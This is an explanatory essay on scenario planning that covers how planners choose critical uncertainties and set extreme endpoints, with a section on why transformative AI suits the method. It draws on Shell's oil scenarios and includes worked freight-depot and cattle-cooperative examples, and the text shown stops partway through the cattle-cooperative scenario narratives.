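# Choosing critical uncertainties and extremes in scenarios about advanced technology

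## What scenario sets are and what planners use them for

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could unfold, rather than a forecast. A scenario set is a handful of scenarios that planners build to use together. Companies, governments and international bodies use scenario sets when a decision will have effects for decades and nobody can forecast the conditions over that time. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 65 percent of companies expected to use scenario planning in 2011.

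Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found more agreement about what a scenario is than writers on the subject have often claimed. They define a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future that deals with forces outside the planner's organisation. It belongs to a set of such stories that planners have prepared as meaningful alternatives to one another. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in the RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, compare a single scenario to a one-legged stool.

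### Scenarios, forecasts, sensitivity tests and visions

Suppose a freight company must decide what kind of depots to build without knowing whether driverless trucks will take over its long routes. Its planners could write four different things about those trucks (the figures are illustrative).

A forecast gives the most likely outcome, such as driverless trucks carrying 45 percent of long-haul freight in 2040. It may include a margin of error, but it commits the forecaster to one view.

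A sensitivity test changes one input to the forecast and recomputes the result. If sensors cost 30 percent more than expected, the share drops to 38 percent. Many documents labeled "scenarios" contain only sensitivity tests. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell, gave the example of a planner supposing that oil may cost $20 or $40 a barrel. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) called such exercises "first-generation" scenarios and thought they were of no help to decision-makers. According to a summary of his views by Future Screening (2015), this is because a single variable never moves alone in the real world. Costly sensors would also change which companies could afford the trucks, and so which companies lobbied for laws to allow them.

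A vision describes a future that somebody wants, such as one in which driverless trucks have almost ended motorway deaths by 2040 and every driver who lost a job has found another. Planners can reason backwards from the vision to the steps that would bring it about, which is called backcasting.

A scenario describes a possible future, which need not be likely or desirable. In one scenario about self-driving trucks, a series of crashes in the early 2030s leads insurers to refuse cover outside fenced corridors. Freight companies move their depots to the ends of the corridors, human drivers keep the last fifty miles, and their wages rise. In a second scenario, insurers might charge so much to cover human drivers that small hauliers go bankrupt and three large companies end up owning the depots. Planners ask how each depot design would fare in both scenarios, without having to decide which is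 more likely.

Writers use "scenario" more loosely than these distinctions imply. *An updated scenario typology* (Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) counts descriptions of probable and preferable futures as "normative" scenarios, and *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) reports that many earlier classifications divide futures into possible, probable and preferable ones. For choosing uncertainties and extremes, the relevant scenarios are those that describe possible futures.

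### Deep uncertainty

Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they often work. Most assume that tomorrow's world will resemble today's, so planners come to trust them in stable years, and they fail when conditions change, which is when planners need them most. Wack's evidence came from Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, who had tracked the best-known American economic forecasters since 1970. The forecasters did well for more than half the period but made large errors on four occasions, all around recessions, recoveries or turns in inflation. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent.

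Long-range forecasts of technology have a worse record. In 1964 T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer published the results of a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. Lempert and colleagues checked the panel's eight specific projections for 2000 and found seven had failed. The panel had expected regional weather control, mining on the Moon and a landing on Mars.

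Better forecasters might have narrowed those errors, but some things cannot be forecast. Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes or even what the possible outcomes are. In Lempert and colleagues' fuller definition, analysts may lack an accepted model of how driving forces (factors that shape how a matter develops, such as the cost of computing or public trust) relate to one another. They may lack probabilities for the quantities in the model, or the parties to the decision may value the outcomes differently. Ordinary risk is easier to handle. Shell's managers routinely staked $5 million or $50 million on a well that might be dry, but they had geological theory, similar rock formations to compare and familiar ways to spread the risk.

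Fully automated depots earn the freight company 100 if driverless trucks take over the long routes and lose 60 if the trucks do not. Convertible depots earn 55 or lose 5. If *p* is the probability that the trucks take over, the expected values are 160*p* − 60 for the automated depots and 60*p* − 5 for the convertible ones, which are equal at *p* = 0.55. An adviser who puts *p* at 0.7 will recommend automation (52 against 37), and one who puts it at 0.4 will recommend the convertible design (19 against 4). If nothing can settle which estimate is right, the calculation can't settle which design to choose. The convertible depots do tolerably in either case, so planners would call them a robust plan, meaning one that does acceptably well across all the futures considered.

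Disagreement over probabilities is worse in politics, because people can choose probabilities that suit the policy they already favour. Lempert and colleagues describe this happening over climate change. They accept that the standard method of weighing outcomes by their probabilities is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold, but they argue that those assumptions fail over the long term. They also don't think a few scenarios will capture the future any better than a single estimate, since any small number of scenarios is bound to be wrong. Testing a plan on paper against several different futures is still useful, because it makes the plan less likely to depend on one of them without anyone noticing.

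### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, usually gets the credit for the method. RAND began in 1946 as a research organisation for the US Air Force, and its staff combined mathematical models with war games in which people played the generals. Kahn wrote imagined accounts of nuclear crises to ask which civil preparations would save lives and which diplomatic moves would worsen or calm a confrontation. He reportedly took the word "scenario" from Hollywood, where the studios had just switched to "screenplay". According to Hughes, Kahn left no procedure that others could clearly reproduce. His successors adopted his willingness to mix disciplines and to use intuition where data were lacking.

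Shell made this a corporate routine. In 1965 it introduced a computer-driven planning system that looked six years ahead, the first year in detail and the other five in outline. Many of the company's commitments ran much longer, and much of what the system forecast even within six years was wrong. That same year Shell assigned a manager named Ted Newland to think about the future at its London headquarters. Wack, who headed planning at Shell's French company and knew Kahn's work, later joined him there. Shell experimented with scenario planning in 1971 and recommended it throughout the group in 1973, the year of the oil shock that made the method famous.

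Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, brought the method to a wider public through his book *The Art of the Long View* and a consultancy, Global Business Network. The consultancy favoured a two-by-two matrix, which crosses two uncertainties to give four scenarios. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) regret that this technique became so dominant that most practitioners do not know it is one of more than two dozen techniques.

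Accounts of the matrix's origin differ. Bishop, Hines and Collins credit it to Wack. Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario operation and write that such matrices were never core to its practice. Wack's own account partly reconciles these views. An early French trial crossed two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the liberalisation of France's oil market, but Wack found the four results too obvious to help anyone decide and moved on to other designs.

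### Three traditions

Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) sort scenario methods into three schools in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*. Doganova gives the schools' usual names in *The scenario method*: intuitive logics, foresight (the French *la prospective*) and probabilistic modified trends.

Intuitive logics is the workshop method that came out of Shell. Participants pool what they know, group the driving forces and write stories from them, now usually with the two-by-two matrix. They then ask whether each story is plausible. Newland and Wack deliberately avoided both probabilities and statements about what ought to happen.

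The French school cared a great deal about what ought to happen. Gaston Berger founded its first centre in 1957, and Pierre Massé brought its ideas into French national planning in the 1960s. RAND's strategists had studied how the United States might respond to events beyond its control. The French planners worked for a state that could shape much of the country they were studying, so they looked for points where intervention would improve the outcome. They also thought a shared picture of a desirable future could get companies and citizens to work towards it. Michel Godet later gave the school formal tools, including matrices that trace indirect effects and a procedure for processing experts' probabilities, and in that respect brought it close to the probabilistic tradition.

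Probabilistic methods begin with a list of possible events and the chance of each. Gordon and Helmer developed one of the best known, cross-impact analysis, and an early version went to Kaiser Aluminium in 1966. The analyst estimates how each event would change the chances of the others, then works out which combinations are most likely. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the law will permit driverless trucks everywhere and a 40 percent chance that the large hauliers will buy them. If the events were independent, the chance of both would be 20 percent. But if permission raises the chance of purchase to 70 percent, the chance of both becomes 35 percent, and the chance of neither rises from 30 to 45 percent. These two coherent outcomes then account for 80 percent of the probability. The method makes people state how events are connected, but it requires probabilities that they can't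 estimate under deep uncertainty.

### What planners do with a set

The most direct use of scenarios is to test a plan against each one and note where it fails. The freight company might find that its automated depots are in the wrong places once insurers confine the trucks to corridors. It can then choose a more robust design or hedge, for example by taking an option on land near the likely corridor ends. Lempert and colleagues point out that the literature gives careful steps for building scenarios but much less guidance on how to compare policies with them.

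Planners also use a set to widen what people are prepared to consider. Shell's senior managers received the 1972 scenarios warmly, but over the following months no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on them. Wack concluded that managers decide according to a mental picture of how the world works, and that scenarios don't affect what they do unless they change that picture. From then on, he aimed to change it. A set can help by showing managers the future they already expect alongside others they would reject if they saw them alone. Wilkinson and Kupers observe that stories also help, because nobody has to be for or against a story.

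The Mont Fleur scenarios did something similar for a whole country during South Africa's transition from apartheid. They had names such as Ostrich, for a government that carried on as before, and Icarus, for one that came to power on promises it could not keep. People who had never read the scenarios could use the names to argue about the choices. Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes a passage in which Wack ranks discovering new strategic options above anticipating risk.

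Finally, planners can use a set to decide which signs to watch. If two scenarios differ in how insurers behave, the terms of insurance contracts are worth watching years before the trucks become common. Schwartz writes that Shell responded faster than others to the fall in oil prices in the early 1980s because its managers had already thought such a fall through. Schwartz was an insider, as were Wilkinson and Kupers, who found no solid examples of Shell anticipating events better than its competitors. They do report a historian's judgement that Shell was perhaps quicker to recognise changes already under way, which is the skill that watching for signs should train.

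### Why transformative AI suits the method

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The essay also lists more concrete cases that would probably qualify. One is AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a change. Another is AI that could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016 at roughly the cost of human labour. The definition does not depend on whether the systems think like people or have every human ability.

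People use "transformative AI" loosely, and Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most newcomers misunderstand it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) try to clarify the term in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* by distinguishing three levels of practically irreversible change. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI would change most of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI, the highest level and the one that matches Open Philanthropy's definition, would also shift the basic measures of human welfare and progress.

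At that level, planners have almost no past cases from which to learn or estimate a base rate. There have been two in about ten thousand years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology caused either.

The timing is also in dispute. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, while around the same time the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Expected dates have since moved much closer. The *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes leading laboratories and researchers as converging on the view that AI may match or exceed human abilities in virtually all domains within a decade, and some company leaders expect this in under five years. Differences of a few years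 still matter, because a training programme or treaty that takes eight years to set up would be useful under some of these timelines and too late under others.

The stakes are large and some of the changes would be practically irreversible, so a society that prepared only for its best guess might not get a second chance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warn against narrow assumptions for this reason. They note that few explorations of advanced AI had used rigorous futures methods, and they recommend scenario planning among other techniques. They also raise the possibility that radical change might come without a milder stage first. Scenario planning would then be less useful for spotting change early, because there would be few signs to see.

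The lack of precedent hampers scenario writers as well as forecasters, because it gives them little basis for judging plausibility. Four scenarios about AI will omit nearly every course that events could take, and Lempert and colleagues call the choice of any such small number ultimately arbitrary. Whether a set is still useful depends on which uncertainties its writers vary between scenarios and how extreme they make the outcomes at either end. They make both decisions before writing the narratives.

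## What makes an uncertainty critical

A workshop can list fifty driving forces, but a set of four scenarios can vary only two or three of them. The standard advice is to vary the critical uncertainties, which are the driving forces whose outcomes are both very uncertain and very important to the decision at hand. Both conditions are necessary because a force with a settled outcome will look the same in every scenario, and planners learn nothing about a plan by varying a force that hardly affects it.

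The definition is hard to apply because people measure uncertainty in different ways and easily mistake a force they care about for one that affects their decision.

### Ranking driving forces

*The Futures Toolkit*, from the UK Government Office for Science, describes a typical procedure that takes about two hours. At least six participants, preferably from varied backgrounds, brainstorm forces under headings such as political, economic, social and technological, so that a group of engineers, for example, doesn't list only technologies. They word each force to make its direction clear, writing "sustained economic growth in China" rather than "the economy". Then they plot the forces on a chart of importance against certainty, grouping related forces as they go. The quarter of the chart a force falls in determines what happens to it next. The freight company examples below are illustrative.

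| Quarter of the chart | What planners do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Important and uncertain | Build scenarios on these forces | The terms on which insurers will cover driverless trucks |
| Important and fairly certain | Act on them now | The retirement of today's older drivers |
| Unimportant and uncertain | Track them in case they become important | Which make of sensor becomes standard |
| Unimportant and fairly certain | Park them | Tyre-noise limits already in law |

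The important and fairly certain forces still appear in the scenarios. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, tells teams to work them into the narratives, since even a high-tech society will have to cope with people moving to cities because of climate change.

Many workshops score forces numerically. UNDP, for example, has teams rate each force from 1 to 5 for impact and for certainty, and discuss the scores until they agree. Impact means breadth (how many people, sectors or regions the force affects) and depth (how much it changes them). Certainty depends largely on agreement within the team. If most members expect the same outcome, they call the force certain, and strong data or visible trends support that judgment.

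*Net zero society* (Government Office for Science, 2024) describes a project on how British society might change by 2050, in which 35 people from government, business and academia scored forces from +4 to −4. Participants judged a force's importance by the scale and duration of its effect on the country's greenhouse gas emissions or energy use, and its uncertainty by whether they could imagine different plausible outcomes. They thought the growth of renewable electricity was important but not very uncertain, because trends and current policies pointed to a fairly clear path. The project finally built on two uncertainties, one about social cohesion and trust in institutions and the other about economic growth and technological progress.

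A team can test whether an outcome is uncertain by checking whether its members disagree about it or can imagine alternatives, but either test can fail. Like-minded people may agree on an outcome that outsiders would consider uncertain. Asking them to imagine alternatives will catch some of these mistakes, but only if someone in the group can think of one. Teams may also confuse two kinds of uncertainty that RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, separates: cognitive uncertainty, where people do not know what will happen, and normative uncertainty, where they disagree about what would be desirable. For example, a team that disagrees about whether driverless trucks would be good for the country may record this as uncertainty about whether the trucks will come.

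### Predetermined elements and the 1973 oil shock

Pierre Wack wanted planners to work out what they could hold fixed before deciding what to vary. He defines predetermined elements as events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can tell that its effects will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. Because the water is already in the river, this is a stronger basis for a forecast than a trend.

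Shell's planners took several years to reach conclusions of this sort about oil. By 1971 two long-range studies had suggested that oil would shift from a buyers' market to a sellers' market, with almost no spare capacity and the Persian Gulf supplying the balance. But Shell's first scenarios left most of the main questions open. In one, existing trends continued. In another, the tax collected by producing governments tripled after they renegotiated their agreement with the oil companies, which was due to happen in 1975, and growth weakened as a result. In a third, economic growth halved, and in a fourth, demand moved from oil to coal and nuclear power.

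These scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers could do nothing with them. In Wack's French trial, combining obvious uncertainties had also led only to simplistic, conflicting strategies. Managers could use geology to help judge a risky well, but the scenarios didn't help them judge which future deserved more weight or how events were connected. Wack came to believe that such first attempts helped planners learn how the system worked, but that they needed a second set of scenarios before anyone could act.

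For the second set of scenarios, the planners studied what each group involved in the oil market wanted. They compared every producing country's reserves with its ability to spend oil money usefully. By the oil companies' reasoning, Saudi Arabia would be pumping 20 million barrels a day by 1985. Its government would then earn far more than it could spend, and inflation would erode the banked surplus while oil in the ground kept its value. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to shrink, so it would do better with higher prices and perhaps lower output. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue. Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20 percent a year, and American natural gas production had levelled off. Importers would soon need much more oil from governments that had good reasons not to increase production.

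In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six scenarios in two families. In the first family, oil supply ran short around 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody dealt with the shortage. The second family assumed that there would be enough oil, mainly to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect this. One of these scenarios required about ten years of low growth, which governments and voters would not have accepted. Another, called "three miracles", required big discoveries everywhere, producers who were happy to deplete their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war, accident or surge in demand while there was no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30 percent chance of yielding the reserves the scenario required. If the prospects of just three provinces were independent, the chance that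 all three would yield enough would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3 percent.

A single force can be partly predetermined and partly uncertain. By 1973 the planners regarded it as settled that prices would rise rapidly during the decade and that producers would hold back output. They left open when this disruption would start, how high prices would go and how the various players would react. Their scenarios contrasted countries that relied on markets with countries where the state intervened, and three simulations put the disruption before, during and after the next economic downturn. The disruption came in October 1973, though the 1972 scenarios had placed it in 1975.

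Later accounts give Shell's scenarios more credit than Wack did. Shell (2013) describes its decision-makers as mentally prepared for the embargo, and according to the magazine strategy+business, the scenario team alerted directors in advance to the 1973 crisis, the price shock of 1979 and the collapse of 1986. But most of the company had not acted on the 1972 scenarios, and Wack writes that the embargo itself won over any managers who still doubted the 1973 set. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less farsighted, had a far deeper impact because senior leaders had more ownership of them.

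Those accounts mostly concern whether managers listened. There is little evidence on whether planners in general can tell a predetermined element from an uncertain one. Shell's oil analysis is one success, but the account comes from the man who led the work, and he doesn't say how many things his team wrongly considered settled. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, found that little empirical research had followed up Wack's idea, although Wack's articles are among the most cited in the field.

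### From impact to the value of information

Shell's analysis was useful because it was relevant to particular decisions, such as whether to keep building refineries and ordering tankers. The usual impact scores are not tied to particular decisions. Participants in the British project scored forces by their effect on emissions. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Wright and Goodwin object that workshops often judge impact on something as general as the viability of the organisation. They would start from specific objectives, such as profit or market share, and rank forces by how much each contributes to the range of possible results. Risk analysts show such a ranking in a tornado diagram, a bar chart with the widest bar at the top.

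This is more exact, but it still measures how far a force moves the results, and a force can move them a long way without affecting what anyone should do. Decision theorists have a measure that avoids this problem, the value of information. It compares the average result of choosing after learning how an uncertainty turns out with the average result of choosing now:

value of learning *U* = E[ max E(*a* | *U*) ] − max E(*a*)

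Here *U* is the uncertainty, *a* is an available option, E is the expected value, and each maximum is the value of the best option. The inner term, E(*a* | *U*), is the average value of option *a* to a planner who knows *U*.

Suppose the freight company must build a depot at site P or site Q. Uncertainty 1 is total freight demand, which adds 50 to the value of both sites if it is high and subtracts 50 if it is low. Uncertainty 2 is the location of a new motorway junction, which adds 20 to the value of P if it opens beside P and subtracts 20 if it opens elsewhere. Before demand is counted, Q is worth 0 wherever the junction opens. The two outcomes of each uncertainty are equally likely, and the uncertainties are independent.

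| | Junction beside P | Junction elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| High demand | P 70, Q 50 | P 30, Q 50 |
| Low demand | P −30, Q −50 | P −70, Q −50 |

Without further information, both sites have an expected value of 0. Learning whether demand will be high or low changes that value to 50 or −50 for both sites alike, so it gives the company no reason to prefer one, and the information is worth nothing. If the company learns where the junction will go, it can build at P when P is worth 20 and at Q, which is worth 0, when P is worth −20. Its expected result is then the average of 20 and 0, so knowing about the junction is worth 10. A tornado diagram would still put demand on top, because demand swings the results by 100 and the junction swings them by only 40.

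The answer depends on which options the company considers. Suppose it could also decline to build, which is worth 0 whatever happens. If it knew what demand would be, it could build when demand is high, for 50, and stay out when demand is low, for an average of 25. Demand would then be more critical than the junction. Planners who rank uncertainties strictly against their existing options may discard an uncertainty that would have led them to a better option. Finding new options is one of the main reasons for writing scenarios, so before planners drop a large force that fails the test, they should ask whether they could do anything that would make it matter.

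The measure also combines the two scores that workshops keep separate. In the earlier example, automated depots earned 100 if driverless trucks took over and lost 60 if they did not, while convertible depots earned 55 or lost 5. At a 50 percent chance of a takeover, knowing the outcome in advance is worth 22.5. At 90 percent, it is worth only 5.5, because the company would build the automated depots anyway and would seldom regret it. The value peaks at 55 percent, where the two designs have the same expected payoff.

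These calculations need probabilities, which people can't agree on under deep uncertainty. Van der Heijden goes further in *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process* and calls subjective probabilities for unique events meaningless. But people who disagree about the odds can still agree about what is critical. The two advisers in the earlier example put the chance of a takeover at 0.4 and 0.7, and so recommended different depots. By their own estimates, knowing whether the takeover would happen would be worth 18 to one and 16.5 to the other.

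Planners can also test each force without probabilities, by asking whether they would choose differently if it turned out the other way. Van der Heijden, a former Shell planner, opens interviews with a similar question, asking managers which three things they would ask an oracle. He uses it to find out what puzzles or worries them. A worried manager might well ask about total demand, so an interviewer looking for critical uncertainties should also ask what the manager would do with the answer.

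### Forces that fit the definition badly

Forces that score highly on both scales can still make poor critical uncertainties, often because they are not independent of one another. RIVM gives the example of high economic growth, which may come with high immigration and faster warming. In the earlier cross-impact example, legal permission for driverless trucks and purchases by large hauliers went together so often that two of the four combinations together had 80 percent of the probability. A matrix built on those forces would devote half its scenarios to the other 20 percent and use both axes for what is nearly a single uncertainty.

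For this reason, both UNDP and the Government Office for Science tell teams to choose independent forces. Teams can merge related forces or drop one, but they can then overlook an important combination. In the same example, there was a 15 percent chance that the law would permit the trucks but the hauliers would not buy them. That future could ruin a company with automated depots, and planners who merge the two forces will miss it unless they add it separately.

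A force may also matter only as the cause or the effect of another. Crashes in the early 2030s might affect a company's choice of depot only through the terms that insurers offered afterwards. A company that knew the terms would not need the crash figures, so it should vary the terms between scenarios and watch crashes as an early sign. Drivers' wages would be largely an effect of where driverless trucks were allowed to go, although they would differ greatly between scenarios and a workshop could easily rate them both important and uncertain. The price of oil was also largely an effect. Wack's team kept estimating it for its scenarios, but made progress by studying the interests of the producers whose decisions would drive it. In the procedure that Wright and Goodwin describe, participants draw arrows from causes to effects, group the connected forces into clusters and rank the clusters instead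 of the separate forces.

Planners should also keep their own choices off the list of uncertainties. If the freight company wrote one scenario in which it bought driverless trucks and another in which it did not, its options would be built into the scenarios, and it could no longer use the scenarios to test them. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) explain in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* that in the basic intuitive logics method, the driving forces lie largely outside the organisation, which does not appear as an actor in the stories. A force can be an uncertainty for one planner and a choice for another. For example, the law on driverless trucks is uncertain for a haulier, but the transport ministry at least partly decides it.

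Forces that an organisation can only partly influence are harder to handle. Shell warned the governments of the main oil-consuming countries about the coming shortage, but its planners concluded that those governments would react only after it happened, so they kept the reaction as an uncertainty. *Driver Mapping*, a facilitation worksheet from the Government Office for Science, includes an optional exercise, for groups with time to spare, in which participants map their organisation's influence over the main forces. Making this exercise optional seems a mistake for a government department that can change many of the forces on its chart.

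The most dangerous case is a force that experts wrongly consider settled. Wack reprints the results of an early 1971 survey in which business executives expected inflation to average nearly 4.5 percent over the coming decade and thought no recession was likely to be worse than that of 1960–61, when industrial production fell by 9 percent. American consumer prices rose by about 7 percent a year over the decade, and the recession that began in 1973 was deeper. Political experts have a similar record. Wright and Goodwin cite Philip Tetlock's study of about 28,000 predictions by some 280 experts, who usually did no better than simple statistical models and tended to explain away their failures.

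A ranking exercise makes it more harmful to wrongly treat a force as certain, because planners then build the error into every scenario and comparing the scenarios won't reveal it. A poorly chosen axis, by contrast, leaves a gap in the set. UNDP warns teams not to call a force certain merely because it fits current trends. The British project's confidence about renewable electricity rested on trends and on policies that a later government could change.

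Shell's planners tested their certainty that the disruption would come soon in two ways that others could copy. First, they listed what would have to happen for it not to come soon. Either reserves on the scale of the Middle East's would be found in a country that could absorb the income, or the consuming countries would seize control of the producers. Second, they wrote two "phantom" scenarios, which they did not believe, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. In these the disruption came five or fifteen years late, because a new oil facility took about five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. If a plan does badly in a phantom scenario, planners have good reason to re-examine the certainty behind it. They can ask people to suppose that the expected event has already failed to happen and to explain why. Wright and Goodwin cite a 1989 experiment in which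 people thought of more causes for an event when they imagined that it had already occurred.

### Dependence on who is in the room

These checks work only if the relevant force is already on the list, and the method has no rule to ensure that it is. RIVM's guide acknowledges that the approach does not specify how to cluster forces, how many critical uncertainties to select or how to combine them. The British toolkit has participants pick the three to five most important forces from the top half of the chart, then recommends starting the scenario exercise with at least ten critical uncertainties. Wright and colleagues attribute this looseness to the lack of underlying axioms, and report that published versions of intuitive logics range from five steps to more than fifteen.

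Wright and Goodwin point out that choosing different forces could produce quite different scenarios. They also cite Frances O'Brien's finding that participants regularly favour economic factors, such as exchange rates and interest rates, and whatever the media are covering. In *How Personal Judgment Influences Scenario Development* (2010), a study of scenarios for rural Europe, Metzger, Rounsevell and colleagues concluded that scenario writers should make their personal judgments explicit, especially where political worldviews may underlie the policies they are comparing. People can also agree on the axes and still disagree about much else. Researchers who spent two years observing professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research report in *Practicing the scenario axes technique* (2006) that the axes did not reconcile different perspectives. The futurists used them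 in three ways, as a backbone, as scaffolding and as a foundation.

Some of this dependence on who attends the workshop is unavoidable and even desirable. Importance is relative to a decision, so a haulier and an insurer ought to choose different forces. Van der Heijden argues that scenarios are test conditions for one organisation's strategy and that other people will usually find them dull. This justifies different ratings of importance but not of uncertainty, because whether insurers will cover driverless trucks outside fenced corridors doesn't depend on who attends.

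Structured elicitation, meaning a fixed procedure for collecting people's judgments, can reduce the influence of the loudest or most senior participants. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) strongly recommend the Delphi technique to companies trying to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They also recommend causal mapping, in which participants draw the causes and consequences of an issue, and encourage cross-impact analysis. People can take part in all three remotely and anonymously. Another approach is to break a vague judgment into smaller ones. In its *Drivers of technological needs project* (2024), the Government Office for Science found it hard to connect individual technologies directly to broad national goals, so it introduced "technical capabilities" as a step in between. Procedures like these make judgments easier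 to inspect, but they cannot supply an idea that no participant has.

Mixed panels are meant to supply the missing ideas. Jefferson (2022), looking back on fifty years of Shell's scenarios, recommends small teams with several disciplines and talents, while the Government Office for Science prefers larger and more diverse groups. Wack brought in "remarkable people", outsiders whose knowledge could challenge the managers' assumptions. This is plausible, but Wright and Goodwin describe the practice as unstructured and unevaluated, and someone still has to choose the outsiders. *Exploring Individual Differences in Scenario Planning Workshops* (2013) develops a theoretical framework for the claim that the mix of thinking styles in a workshop is likely to be critical to its success. Running several sessions with different groups, which the British toolkit suggests as a way to include more perspectives,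 is also a simpler check. If engineers, drivers and insurers separately put the same force in the top corner of the chart, the choice depends less on who attended.

Decision tests also give participants something more definite to argue about than a score. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cut 25 factors about AI to 9. Anyone who doubts a cut like that can ask which plan would change if a discarded factor were restored. Participants still have to supply the options and estimate what each is worth, unless analysts have a model they can search for the conditions under which a plan fails. But two panels that choose different forces can test the same plan against both sets of scenarios. If the plan works in both, their disagreement hardly matters to the decision. If it fails in one, they know which force to investigate next.

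## Turning uncertainties into axes and contrasting worlds

Planners usually turn a critical uncertainty into an axis, which is a line between two contrasting outcomes called endpoints. For example, the future price of cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks, could become an axis running from half the price of beef to three times the price. Two axes drawn at right angles make a two-by-two matrix, and each of its four corners combines one endpoint from each axis. Planners then write a story about how the world could end up in each corner.

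### The eight stages of intuitive logics

The matrix comes late in a procedure that *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) divides into eight stages. The following example takes a cooperative of cattle farmers through all of them.

In stage one, the team chooses a focal issue and a date. The cooperative has two ageing slaughterhouses. It could replace them with one large plant, which would need 25 busy years to pay for itself, or refit them for much less. The team therefore chooses the demand for slaughtering members' cattle up to 2050 as its focal issue.

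In stage two, participants list the driving forces, first alone and then as a group, according to Wright, Bradfield and Cairns in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*. Their sample notes use neutral words such as "level" and "extent". The British toolkit described earlier has participants state a direction, but here they leave it open until stage four. The farmers write down the cost of the broth that feeds the cells, the size of the tanks, the price of electricity, methane targets, river pollution, farmers' political influence, religious rulings on cultivated meat and the supply of slaughterhouse workers.

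In stage three, participants group these forces into clusters and draw arrows from causes to effects, so that each cluster leads to a single "resolved outcome". In an example from Wright and his co-authors, eight forces, including interest rates, land zoning and developers' interest, affect the level of growth in inner-city housing. In the farmers' first cluster, broth, tanks and electricity affect the price of cultivated mince relative to beef mince. In another, methane targets, pollution and political influence lead to an annual charge on each animal. The outcome of a third cluster is shoppers' willingness to eat cultivated meat, and that of a fourth is the wages of slaughterhouse workers.

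In stage four, the team sets the endpoints for each cluster by describing "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes by the chosen date. It also redraws the arrows to show how each outcome would come about. The outcomes can be numbers or a contrast in words. The farmers decide that cultivated mince could cost half as much as beef mince or three times as much, and that the charge could be nothing or €300 per animal per year. The wording of the request matters, since Derbyshire and his co-authors found in an experiment that people gave more extreme values when asked for "surprising" ones.

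In stage five, the team ranks the clusters by the uncertainty of their outcomes and their impact on the focal issue, and keeps the top two. An advantage over scoring bare forces is that, after stage four, everyone has the same two outcomes in mind for each cluster. The farmers keep the price of cultivated mince and the charge on cattle, with shoppers' willingness a close third.

Stage six crosses the two axes:

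| | No charge on cattle | €300 charge per animal |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivated mince costs three times as much as beef | Full Pens | Thin Herds |
| Cultivated mince costs half as much as beef | Steak Nights | Quiet Yards |

In stage seven, the team adds short descriptors to each corner, such as the size of the herd, who still buys beef and what rival plants are doing. Clusters that were not chosen in stage five can return here as details. In stage eight, small groups turn the descriptors into narratives that give the main events, their order and the reason each one happens. The farmers' four scenarios might read as follows.

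In Full Pens, cultivated meat never gets beyond a few expensive restaurants. Bacteria keep spoiling the larger tanks, so producers stay with small ones, and investors leave after two big bankruptcies in 2033. The government announces a charge on cattle, but farmers block the ports with tractors and the next coalition drops the plan. Members keep nearly as many animals in 2050 as in the 2020s. Slaughterhouse workers have become hard to find, and large plants with machines for the heaviest work do best.

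The tanks fail in Thin Herds too, but several summers of poisoned lakes turn townspeople against livestock. The charge starts at €50 in 2031 and reaches €300 by 2040, with a matching tariff so importers can't undercut local farmers. Beef becomes a luxury, and families eat more chicken and beans. Half the members give up cattle. The remaining farms are far apart, so trucking cattle to one central plant costs more per animal.

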